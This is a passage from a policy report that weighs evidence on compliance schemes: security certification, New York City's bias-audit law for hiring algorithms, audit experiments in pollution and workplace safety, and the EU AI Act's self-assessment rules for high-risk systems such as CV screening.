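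Janovsky and colleagues then tested whether products that underwent stricter evaluation had fewer or less severe flaws during their certificates' lifetimes. In the table, −1 would mean that more strictly evaluated products always did better, and 0 would mean that there was no link.

| Stricter requirement | Number of flaws | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
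| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Procedures for fixing reported flaws | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Products with higher assurance levels did not have noticeably fewer known flaws, but their flaws tended to be less severe. Janovsky and colleagues call the links with severity strong, but "moderate" would be a better word, because a correlation of −0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in severity rankings.

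Factors other than the evaluation may entirely explain the link. Products certified at high levels are often simpler or more specialised than an operating system, which may limit the damage a flaw can do. The severity score also rates flaws lower when they require physical access to a device, so some kinds of hardware will look safer under any certification scheme.

In the last row, makers with better procedures for fixing flaws had slightly more known flaws, perhaps because they look for flaws and publish what they find. Janovsky and colleagues report no positive links, but they tested only for negative ones. From their figures, a test for a positive link here would have given a p-value of about 0.006.

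The analysis also leaves out smart cards, which often have high assurance levels, because their makers rarely report flaws to the database. The database contained only two distinct flaws for certified cards, one of them ROCA. The analysis has no comparison group of uncertified products, so it can't show whether certification itself reduced the number of flaws.

### The flaws that laboratories catch

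Public databases don't include flaws that a maker fixes before its product goes on sale. Patel says laboratory tests are designed to catch problems such as a device accepting an outdated protocol that it should refuse, trusting a forged digital certificate, or losing a security setting when it restarts. Patel also thinks that a laboratory with an honest list of a product's components will reliably catch known flaws in them.

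When testing uncovers a problem, the maker sometimes has to change the product, but sometimes it only corrects the claims in the security target and leaves the product as it was. Testing is also more thorough where it is easy. Patel found it simple to test how a device answers incoming connections but much harder to test the connections it starts itself, yet the certificate records a pass for both. Patel gives no figures for how often laboratories find serious flaws, and confidentiality rules prevent evaluators from describing individual cases.

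*Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited* (Švenda, 2025) lists 26 publicly known attacks on smart cards and similar hardware since 1996. Academics alone found 16, and evaluation laboratories helped to find only two. These counts may understate the laboratories' work, because academics need to publish their discoveries while laboratories normally keep theirs confidential. Švenda, who helped to discover ROCA, believes that makers and laboratories have found many problems they never disclosed. He credits them and government bodies with raising the general standard of security.

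He also points out that a laboratory has to balance tough analysis against keeping the maker as a customer. The companies that scan online shops for PCI DSS face the same conflict. Under Common Criteria, a national body reviews the laboratory's work as an additional safeguard, but it doesn't normally test the product itself. The national body could help settle the argument by publishing how many flaws laboratories find each year and how many the makers fix before certification, without naming the products.

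### The EU's successor scheme

The EU has replaced its members' national Common Criteria schemes with a single scheme, EUCC. Countries have been able to issue EUCC certificates since 27 February 2025, and France's ANSSI had issued the first two by early April, according to ENISA's *First EUCC Cybersecurity Certificates Set Sails from France* (2025). The national schemes have not been allowed to issue new certificates since March 2026, according to atsec's *One year of EUCC*.

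EUCC has two assurance levels, based on the risk of the product's intended use. It keeps the evaluation framework that 17 member states already shared, and makers can convert their old certificates after a check against the new requirements (Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Launches First Cybersecurity Certification for Digital Products*). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has invited companies to join trial evaluations that connect EUCC with the Cyber Resilience Act, a broader law on the security of digital products.

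In May 2025 Švenda judged that EUCC had "changed little", because the system remained largely closed and detailed evaluation reports were still not public. It was too early to tell how the scheme had affected security, and the secrecy makes that effect harder to measure.

Janovsky and colleagues recommend publishing makers' impact analyses and designing tests that outsiders can repeat. They also want certifying bodies to explain why a certificate has ended. They found 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, and only two of those products had a known flaw. Outsiders can't tell whether the other 41 ended for commercial reasons or because of an undisclosed problem.

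## New York City's audit law for hiring algorithms

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use software to sort job applicants to have it audited for bias every year and to publish the results. By contrast, most of what a laboratory learns about a certified chip or firewall stays secret. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the New York law as the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

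### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The final rule, reproduced with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), limits that phrase to three situations. The employer:

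- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives it more weight than any other factor; or
- uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including people's decisions.

The law therefore doesn't cover an employer that gives a tool's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight and never uses the score to overrule a person's decision.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also notify candidates who live in the city and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

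A first violation costs up to $500 and each later one between $500 and $1,500. Each day of illegal use is a separate violation, so a year of it could cost about $547,000. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, says in its guidance *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers are responsible for violations, not the company that made the tool. The city doesn't approve auditors.

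### A ratio with no pass mark

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In this invented example, a tool screens 200 applicants.

| | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
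| Women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.60 |

If 40 women had advanced, their ratio would have been 0.80. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US federal hiring guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group.

Local Law 144 sets no such threshold. The employer in the example must publish the 0.60 and may then keep using the tool. DCWP confirms that the law does not require any particular action in response to an audit's findings, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. The city's sample audit, for an imaginary tool that scores "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women.

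Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure can't reliably detect bias. Suppose a tool ranks ten men and ten women, with men in the first five places and women in the next five. Half of each group is above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates no disparity, but an employer that interviews only the top five will meet no women.

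The rule also does not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*).

### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search employers' websites and job advertisements as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Across 391 employers, the team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates; 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had a report.

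The method missed any notice that an employer sends only after someone applies. The sample also came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it covered few low-wage jobs.

A missing report isn't necessarily a violation. The employer may not use such a tool, may have correctly decided that its use of one falls outside the law, or may have put the report somewhere the students didn't look. But it may also never have heard of the law, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the rest are breaking the law. The 18 employers with reports make up 5% of the sample, but nobody knows what share of the employers required to publish a report did so.

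Letting employers judge their own scope also makes it easier not to comply. The test depends on how much weight recruiters give to a score, which only the employer knows. Two employers can buy the same product and describe their hiring differently, and only one of them will owe an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were probably right, but no outsider could check. (The EU AI Act similarly lets some providers decide that their own system isn't high-risk.)

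Employers with bad audit results have another reason not to publish them, because the results could be used as evidence in a discrimination claim. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may see a city fine as the smaller risk. The federal settlement they cite was for $365,000, less than a year of maximum fines, but a fine could still seem less risky to employers who don't expect the city to collect the maximum.

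### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This seems to contradict Wright and colleagues, who found only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8.

Most of the difference comes from what each team counted. A full audit in the city's format has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, as the earlier figures imply, about 41% of full audits would contain at least one. This estimate is rough because the ratios within an audit aren't independent, but it is not far from 53%. One low ratio is therefore weak evidence of discrimination, because with so many comparisons, some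 of them between very small groups, a few low ratios will occur by chance.

Missing data could change the results much more. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and DCWP doesn't allow auditors to estimate it. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, which gives women a ratio of 0.90. Another 40 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women and none advanced, the true rate for women would be 45 out of 140, or 32%, and the ratio would fall to 0.64. Using worst cases like this one, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

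Some audits were also poorly done. More than half contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's formula if the auditor compares every group with the one selected most often. In 86% of the audits, the team could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to publish. The rule lets auditors use test data when there are too few real applicants, and in some cases the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random, so the audit revealed nothing about the hiring tool.

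A job seeker may learn little about an employer from the audit it posts, even if the audit is careful. Employers that use the same tool can pool their data, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

### How the city checked

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DCWP received two complaints about hiring tools in those two years, according to Hoodline (2026).

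The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI, a consulting firm that carries out these bias audits.

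DCWP reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Nobody has proved the 17 violations, but the difference between the two counts is large. Neither review included employers that had published nothing.

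In its reply, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and more thorough reviews of audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

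The lack of evidence is a poor defence when an agency waits for complaints and most callers can't reach it. Applicants also can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. Wright and colleagues partly blamed the law, which they read as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed, and the law's text seems to support the Comptroller, since it lets the city go to court to correct violations without requiring a complaint.

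### What changed in 2026

DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that algorithmic decisions are among his early priorities, and that the agency has more money, more staff, and a new research and analytics division. These changes could matter more than the promises in DCWP's reply, because checking how an employer uses a score requires investigators with technical skills.

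The law's main weaknesses seem to remain. DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentions no change to the rule that lets employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. A bill introduced in the city council in May would create an office to handle complaints about AI, according to Hoodline. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. If that study covers only people who already have jobs, it will miss applicants a tool rejected.

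Illinois has gone further. Since January 2026, its human rights law has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited them from using it in a discriminatory way, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

### What the law achieved

Before Local Law 144, outsiders had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups. Gerchick and colleagues could find so many flaws because the law had made 116 audits public. Eleven auditing organisations carried out these audits, which covered tools from 22 vendors. Some vendors published audits themselves, although the law does not require them to.

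Wright and colleagues criticize the law, but they think it is most likely to change the industry by making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. This is only one company's account, and its applicants may not be better off, because the recruiters who replaced the software could be more or less biased than the software was.

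Other governments can also improve on the law when they write their own. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built auditing software based on the New York law's requirements and, in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, offered lessons to cities and states planning similar laws. Their company sells audits and would gain from more such laws, but the practical problems they list, such as unreliable data, match those independent researchers found.

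Several changes to the law would take little effort. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the regulator in a standard format, and that the regulator publish all of them in one place, including old ones. Wright and colleagues would define a covered tool by what it does, so that any software that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, regardless of how much weight the employer gives it. The second change would improve compliance more, because a regulator could then tell from the software itself whether an employer needed an audit.

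### Did hiring become fairer?

Nobody seems to have measured whether discrimination has gone up or down under the law. Wright and colleagues concluded that the law's design makes this impossible for researchers to know.

The published audits can't show whether the law reduced harm. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the old ones, and any change in the results was hard to interpret without knowing whether the vendor had altered the tool. Impact ratios also compare only how groups fare with the software, and a fairer tool won't help much if interviewers then reject the people it used to screen out.

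A proper evaluation would need employers' records of who applied, who advanced at each stage and who was hired, by sex and race, from before and after July 2023. Researchers could then use difference-in-differences to compare jobs in New York City with the same employers' jobs elsewhere. They would have to include employers that say they are exempt and those that switched their tools off, because the law may have affected those employers most. The law also covers city agencies, so the city could start with its own records.

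Researchers could also send employers matched fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and check whether the gap in reply rates is smaller in New York City than elsewhere. This needs no cooperation from employers, but it needs a very large sample. If 24% of applications with one kind of name get a reply, against 20% with another, and the law has halved that gap in the city, researchers would need about 55,000 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need results from before July 2023 to show that the gap had not always been smaller in the city. The next city or state to pass such a law could get these earlier results by paying for a first round of applications before its law takes effect.

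## What separated the checklists that reduced risk from those that did not

Most of the other schemes, like New York's hiring law, have several weaknesses at once, so no single case can show which weakness mattered most. Comparing the cases narrows the possibilities, and experiments on factory pollution and workplace safety can test some of them.

In the table, "strong" means someone directly tested a large sample, "fair" means the evidence is direct but patchy, and "weak" means something else could easily explain the result.

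| Case | Who checked | What they examined | Items | Enforcement | Is harm visible? | Items done? | Less exposure? | Less harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU cookie banners | Site owner, occasionally a regulator | Mostly the visible banner | Fairly specific | Patchy | Rarely | Mostly no (strong) | Somewhat (fair) | Not measured |
| British public websites | Government testers | Working site | Specific | Persistent follow-up | Yes | Rarely at first, often later (strong) | Fewer barriers (fair) | Not measured |
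| Suppliers' accessibility forms | Supplier | Unclear to the buyer | Specific | Very little | Yes | Often no (fair) | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hospital attestations | Hospital | Papers | Vague | Rare | Partly | Mostly no (fair) | Unclear (weak) | Not measured |
| PCI DSS | Merchant and a scanning company, plus an auditor for some large merchants | Answers and an outside scan | Very specific | Weak | Partly | Often no (fair) | Not measured | Not measured |
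| ISO 27001 and SOC 2 | Certifier or accountant the firm pays | Varies | Flexible | By customers | Partly | Unknown | Not measured | Not measured |
| Cyber Essentials | Licensed company | Answers, plus systems at the higher level | Five specific controls | Yearly renewal | Partly | Unknown | Probably (weak) | Probably fewer claims (weak) |
| Common Criteria | Laboratory the maker pays | Working product, within limits the maker sets | Specific | No pass, no certificate | Rarely | Probably (weak) | Unclear (weak) | Not measured |
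| New York hiring audits | Auditor the employer pays | Hiring data | Exact formula, no pass mark | Almost none | Rarely | Unknown | Not measured | Not measured |

The British website testers, who kept writing to organisations until most had acted, have the clearest record of success. Cyber Essentials relies mostly on firms' own answers but may also work, perhaps because its short list covers common kinds of attack. It is the only scheme here with any figures on harm, but they cover losses to the insured firms, not to their customers.

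Visible harm doesn't seem to be enough to make a checklist work. Anyone can find out in minutes whether a website traps keyboard users, yet library suppliers went on making false claims for years because few buyers checked. Precise requirements aren't enough either, since PCI DSS has hundreds of them and New York prescribes a formula. The remaining explanations are whether the checker is independent of the firm, whether the checker tests the real system, and whether a firm that fails faces consequences. The British testing had all three to some degree, so the table can't show which of them mattered.

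### When the polluter doesn't choose the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and plants paid an average of about 24,000 ($480). At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

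Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these arrangements for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. At those plants:

- the researchers assigned an auditor at random;
- the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund;
- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings;
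- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

The other plants kept the old arrangements. Near the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of these plants, without reporting them to the regulator. Auditors had reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal under the old arrangements and about 5% under the new ones.

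Some audit firms worked at plants with and without the new rules, and they reported more violations where the rules applied, so the new arrangements did not simply attract more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme readings cuts it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

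The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The plants that cleaned up were those furthest above the limit, so an evaluator who only counted passes would have missed the improvement. The regulator often threatened to close plants at more than ten times the limit, or cut off their power, but it seldom did either to plants slightly over the limit. Honest audits therefore seem to have worked by exposing plants to penalties that the regulator was already willing to impose.

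The experiment measured pollution, so it shows lower exposure but not whether fewer people became ill. It also tested the changes as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every plant under the new rules. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat visits, for instance, a randomly assigned auditor could still take money from the plant for a good report. They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

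Gujarat later changed its scheme to reduce conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* (2025) reports that India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random. But the rules leave payment to later guidelines, so plants may still pay their auditors directly.

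The companies that scan online shops, the laboratories that test smart cards, the accountants who write SOC 2 reports and New York's bias auditors all work for the firms they check. The best evidence that this matters comes from Gujarat. Its solution would need some changes, because an auditor may need months to learn a large company's computer systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. Gujarat's repeat checks would be easier to copy. Rahaman and colleagues did something similar when they built an online shop with deliberate flaws and compared each scanner's results with the flaws they had planted.

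### What an easy certificate attracts

Gujarat's plants had to have an audit. Where certification is voluntary, a weak check can also affect who applies.

In the 2000s many American websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which awarded it based largely on what applicants said about themselves. Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared TRUSTe's members with safety tests of about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor, which ran the tests, entered a new email address in each site's forms to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on an isolated virtual computer to look for spyware. Of the sites with the seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of the others.

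A seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are likelier to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

For TRUSTe the figures were 0.17% and 0.38%, so the seal was a reason to be slightly more suspicious of a site. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex sites, those with downloads or sign-up forms. The journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (2011), reports the same result.

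TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's finding that certified sites did worse on SiteAdvisor's tests, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. These facts about the procedure don't explain the result. A better objection is that TRUSTe's rules didn't limit downloads or the amount of email a site could send, so a site could obey them all and still fail the tests. Edelman answers that ordinary visitors take a seal as a general sign of good conduct, which seems right.

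The size of the gap is less certain. Only 50 certified sites failed, and Edelman's separate count of TRUSTe's full membership in January 2006 gives 3.4%. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But a later FTC case supports the claim that TRUSTe's checks were weak. The FTC (2015) alleged that TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe settled the case.

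A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample failed (1%), though that is too few to rule out chance. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, had issued 631 certificates, and later closed to new applicants. Closer checks are slow and expensive, and a firm that only wants a logo will go elsewhere. Rahaman and colleagues suspected the same problem among companies that sell security scans.

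A scheme can also look more effective than it is because of how its members are selected. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) reports that members of its voluntary safety programme have injury rates far below average. But a below-average rate is a condition of joining, as Levine (2012) pointed out in testimony to Congress.

### Inspections by lottery

From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Because firms didn't choose whether to take part, this avoids the problem of selection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar ones that had not been picked. After inspection, firms had an estimated 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than they would have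 had without it.

The study counted workers' compensation claims instead of firms' own injury logs, which often become more complete after an inspection. Levine and colleagues found no loss of jobs or sales, although their estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out an 8% fall.

In his testimony, Levine likened the study to a clinical trial, but a US Department of Labor review rated its evidence only "moderate". The researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw, so they had to construct the comparison group themselves.

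A study of federal OSHA inspections avoided this weakness by using a lottery to choose among 13,251 workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that the chosen workplaces had 3% fewer injuries that kept someone off work, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The 3% figure understates the effect of an inspection, because about a fifth of the chosen workplaces were not inspected and about a quarter of the others were inspected within three years. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that an inspection under the same programme reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. The 3% figure deserves at least as much weight, because the team had committed to that analysis in advance.

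*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put a workplace on OSHA's main inspection list, and estimated that an inspection cut injuries by about 20%. In the 2007 data alone, the effect was small and could have been due to chance. Li and Singleton say that most earlier studies found little or no effect, whereas Levine reads most of the earlier research as finding a benefit. The safest estimate seems to be a 3% to 10% reduction in injuries.

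That is modest, but it is a reduction in actual injuries, which none of the technology studies can match. It also supports the idea that British websites improved because someone checked them. But an inspector sees the real workplace, explains what is wrong and can start a process that ends in a fine, and we can't tell from these studies which of these prevents injuries.

### Vague duties or exact ones

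Many privacy and security laws are vague, unlike Gujarat's pollution limits and most safety rules, which are fairly exact. Scholars disagree about whether this vagueness is a weakness.

The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that firms can end up defining the laws they are supposed to obey, a process she called legal endogeneity. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) summarises how it works. A legislature passes a vague law, and compliance staff decide what it means in practice, usually with efficiency and their company's legal risk in mind. They introduce policies, training and checklists. As these become common, judges and officials start to accept them as evidence of compliance, whether or not they achieve the law's purpose.

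Lauren Edelman developed the theory from American laws on workplace discrimination. Waldman applies it to privacy, drawing on interviews with engineers, privacy staff and executives who sell compliance software. He adds that clear rules can also fail if they mainly require procedures, because software can then produce the required records.

Bamberger and Mulligan see more promise in flexible duties, which can lead firms to build expertise. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, they interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders. They later did scores of interviews in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and Britain, according to IAPP's *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'* (2016). *Privacy on the Ground* (2024), their book first published in 2015, concludes that companies managed privacy best in Germany and the United States, where the rules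 were more ambiguous. In France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, companies tended to rely on compliance procedures that were less integrated into everyday work.

These studies describe what companies do, but they don't measure whether anyone's data became safer. Leading privacy officers are also a poor guide to what the average firm does, and we can't tell from Waldman's interviews how common empty compliance is.

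Several of the cases support the arguments of Waldman and Lauren Edelman. In the M.D. Anderson case, the appeals court suggested that a signed promise might count as an encryption mechanism, which is close to the deference they describe. Hospitals could largely decide how to analyse their risks, and New York employers can in effect decide whether the hiring law applies to them.

Other evidence is more favorable to Bamberger and Mulligan's view. A firm could satisfy all of PCI DSS's exact controls and still leave serious gaps. On cookie banners, Spanish sites passed the visible test most often, but visitors from Germany encountered slightly fewer trackers than visitors from Spain. This fits the idea that detailed rules produce tidy procedures, though a comparison of two countries is weak evidence.

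Whether a checklist or a broad duty works better may depend on the firm. In Kwon and Johnson's 2013 study, compliance helped only the hospitals with immature security operations. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed people at firms roughly comparable to the mature hospitals, but a law also has to work for less mature firms. A short list of exact items seems more useful to a firm with no specialists, while a broad duty seems more useful to one that employs several. The evidence is thin because the hospitals rated their own compliance.

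### How far nine cases can go

The table has five columns that describe how a scheme works or how visible its harm is. Even if each column allowed only "yes" or "no", there would be 32 possible combinations, and the table has only nine cases. That is enough to suggest explanations, but not to show that independent testing, for example, would have made the hospital programme effective.

The table also includes only cases that somebody studied. Researchers can visit 250,000 websites with an automated browser, but they can't inspect server rooms on that scale, and scandals attract more attention than checklists that work. The true mix of successes and failures could therefore be better or worse than the table suggests.

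Readers also can't use the table to rank the schemes by how much good they did, because a reject button added to a banner, a repaired web page and an avoided insurance claim are different kinds of improvement. Some of the table's verdicts are debatable. For example, a reader who gives no weight to the insurer's unpublished data would rate Cyber Essentials "unknown".

The pollution and safety studies have better methods, but they come from fields where people can measure pollution or count injured workers. Nobody has yet tested whether random assignment and repeat checks would make privacy or security auditors more honest, or whether fewer people would then be harmed.

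## High-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act: what the record predicts

The EU AI Act applies the methods used in the nine privacy, accessibility, security and hiring cases to AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Most providers (the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name) will check their own compliance, much as suppliers do when they fill in an accessibility form. The EU has postponed providers' main duties from August 2026 to December 2027, so there is still time to write down predictions before anyone knows the results.

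### One CV-screening tool, step by step

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads job applicants' CVs, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and shows recruiters the 20 highest. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, and filtering job applications is one of them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page also gives CV-sorting software as an example.

The provider can still declare that its system isn't high-risk under Article 6(3) if the system poses no significant risk of harm and only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. A tool that copies dates and job titles from CVs into a table could qualify. The scoring tool shouldn't qualify, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk, and profiling includes using personal data to predict how well someone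 will perform at work.

A provider that claims an exemption must write down its reasons, show them to an authority on request and register the system in a public EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish the registration requirement, but Parliament and the Council kept a simpler version, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The public entry will still show which exemption the provider claims, but the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where it sells the system.

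If the provider accepts that its tool is high-risk, it has five main sets of duties:

- Risk management: identify foreseeable risks, reduce them to an acceptable level, and test the tool against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.
- Data: train and test the tool on relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine the data for bias.
- Documentation: describe how the tool works and how the provider tested it, make the tool keep logs, and give employers instructions that state its accuracy.
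- Human oversight: design the tool so that a recruiter can understand its output, overrule it and stop it.
- Accuracy and security: keep both at an appropriate level while the tool is in use.

Words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate" give the provider much discretion. Unlike New York's hiring law, which prescribes a formula but has no pass mark, the AI Act requires a pass mark and lets the provider choose both the mark and the formula. A provider could decide in advance that women's selection rate must be at least 70% of men's, measure 72% and record a pass, although the same result would fail the American four-fifths rule. An authority could object that 70% is too low, but it would first have to ask for the file.

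Under a new Article 4a, the provider may use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, to look for bias. It may do this only if strictly necessary and if no other data would work, and it must delete the data afterwards. Such data could fill some of the gaps that weakened New York's audits, where employers often didn't know applicants' race, but the provider would still have to obtain it.

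The provider then assesses its own tool, using a procedure that Annex VI calls internal control. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the technical documentation shows the tool complies, and that its design process and monitoring match the documentation. Nobody outside the company has to look at the tool. The provider signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules) and registers the tool. A provider that makes a false declaration risks a fine.

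After the sale, the employer must assign competent people to oversee the tool and tell applicants that it is using the tool. The provider must collect data on how the tool performs and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could count. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. If the provider later makes a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or any change to the tool's purpose, it must repeat the assessment.

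Many CV tools may be exempt from these duties for years. If the provider sold at least one copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. Providers therefore have a reason to make a first sale before the 2027 date and to describe later changes as minor.

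What outsiders can check depends on which documents they can see.

| What the provider produces | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| The exemption it claims | Anyone, in the EU database |
| Its reasons for claiming the exemption | Authorities, on request |
| Technical documentation and test results | Authorities, on request |
| Declaration of conformity and instructions for use | Anyone, in the EU database |
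| Reports of serious incidents | Authorities |

### When an outsider has to check

Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body, an assessor that an EU state has designated. These systems identify people at a distance, sort them by physical characteristics or infer their emotions. Their providers can use internal control, which means assessing their own systems, if they fully apply harmonised standards. Otherwise a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation under Annex VII. It can demand more tests, and it must run its own if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, as makers of security chips choose and pay their assessors.

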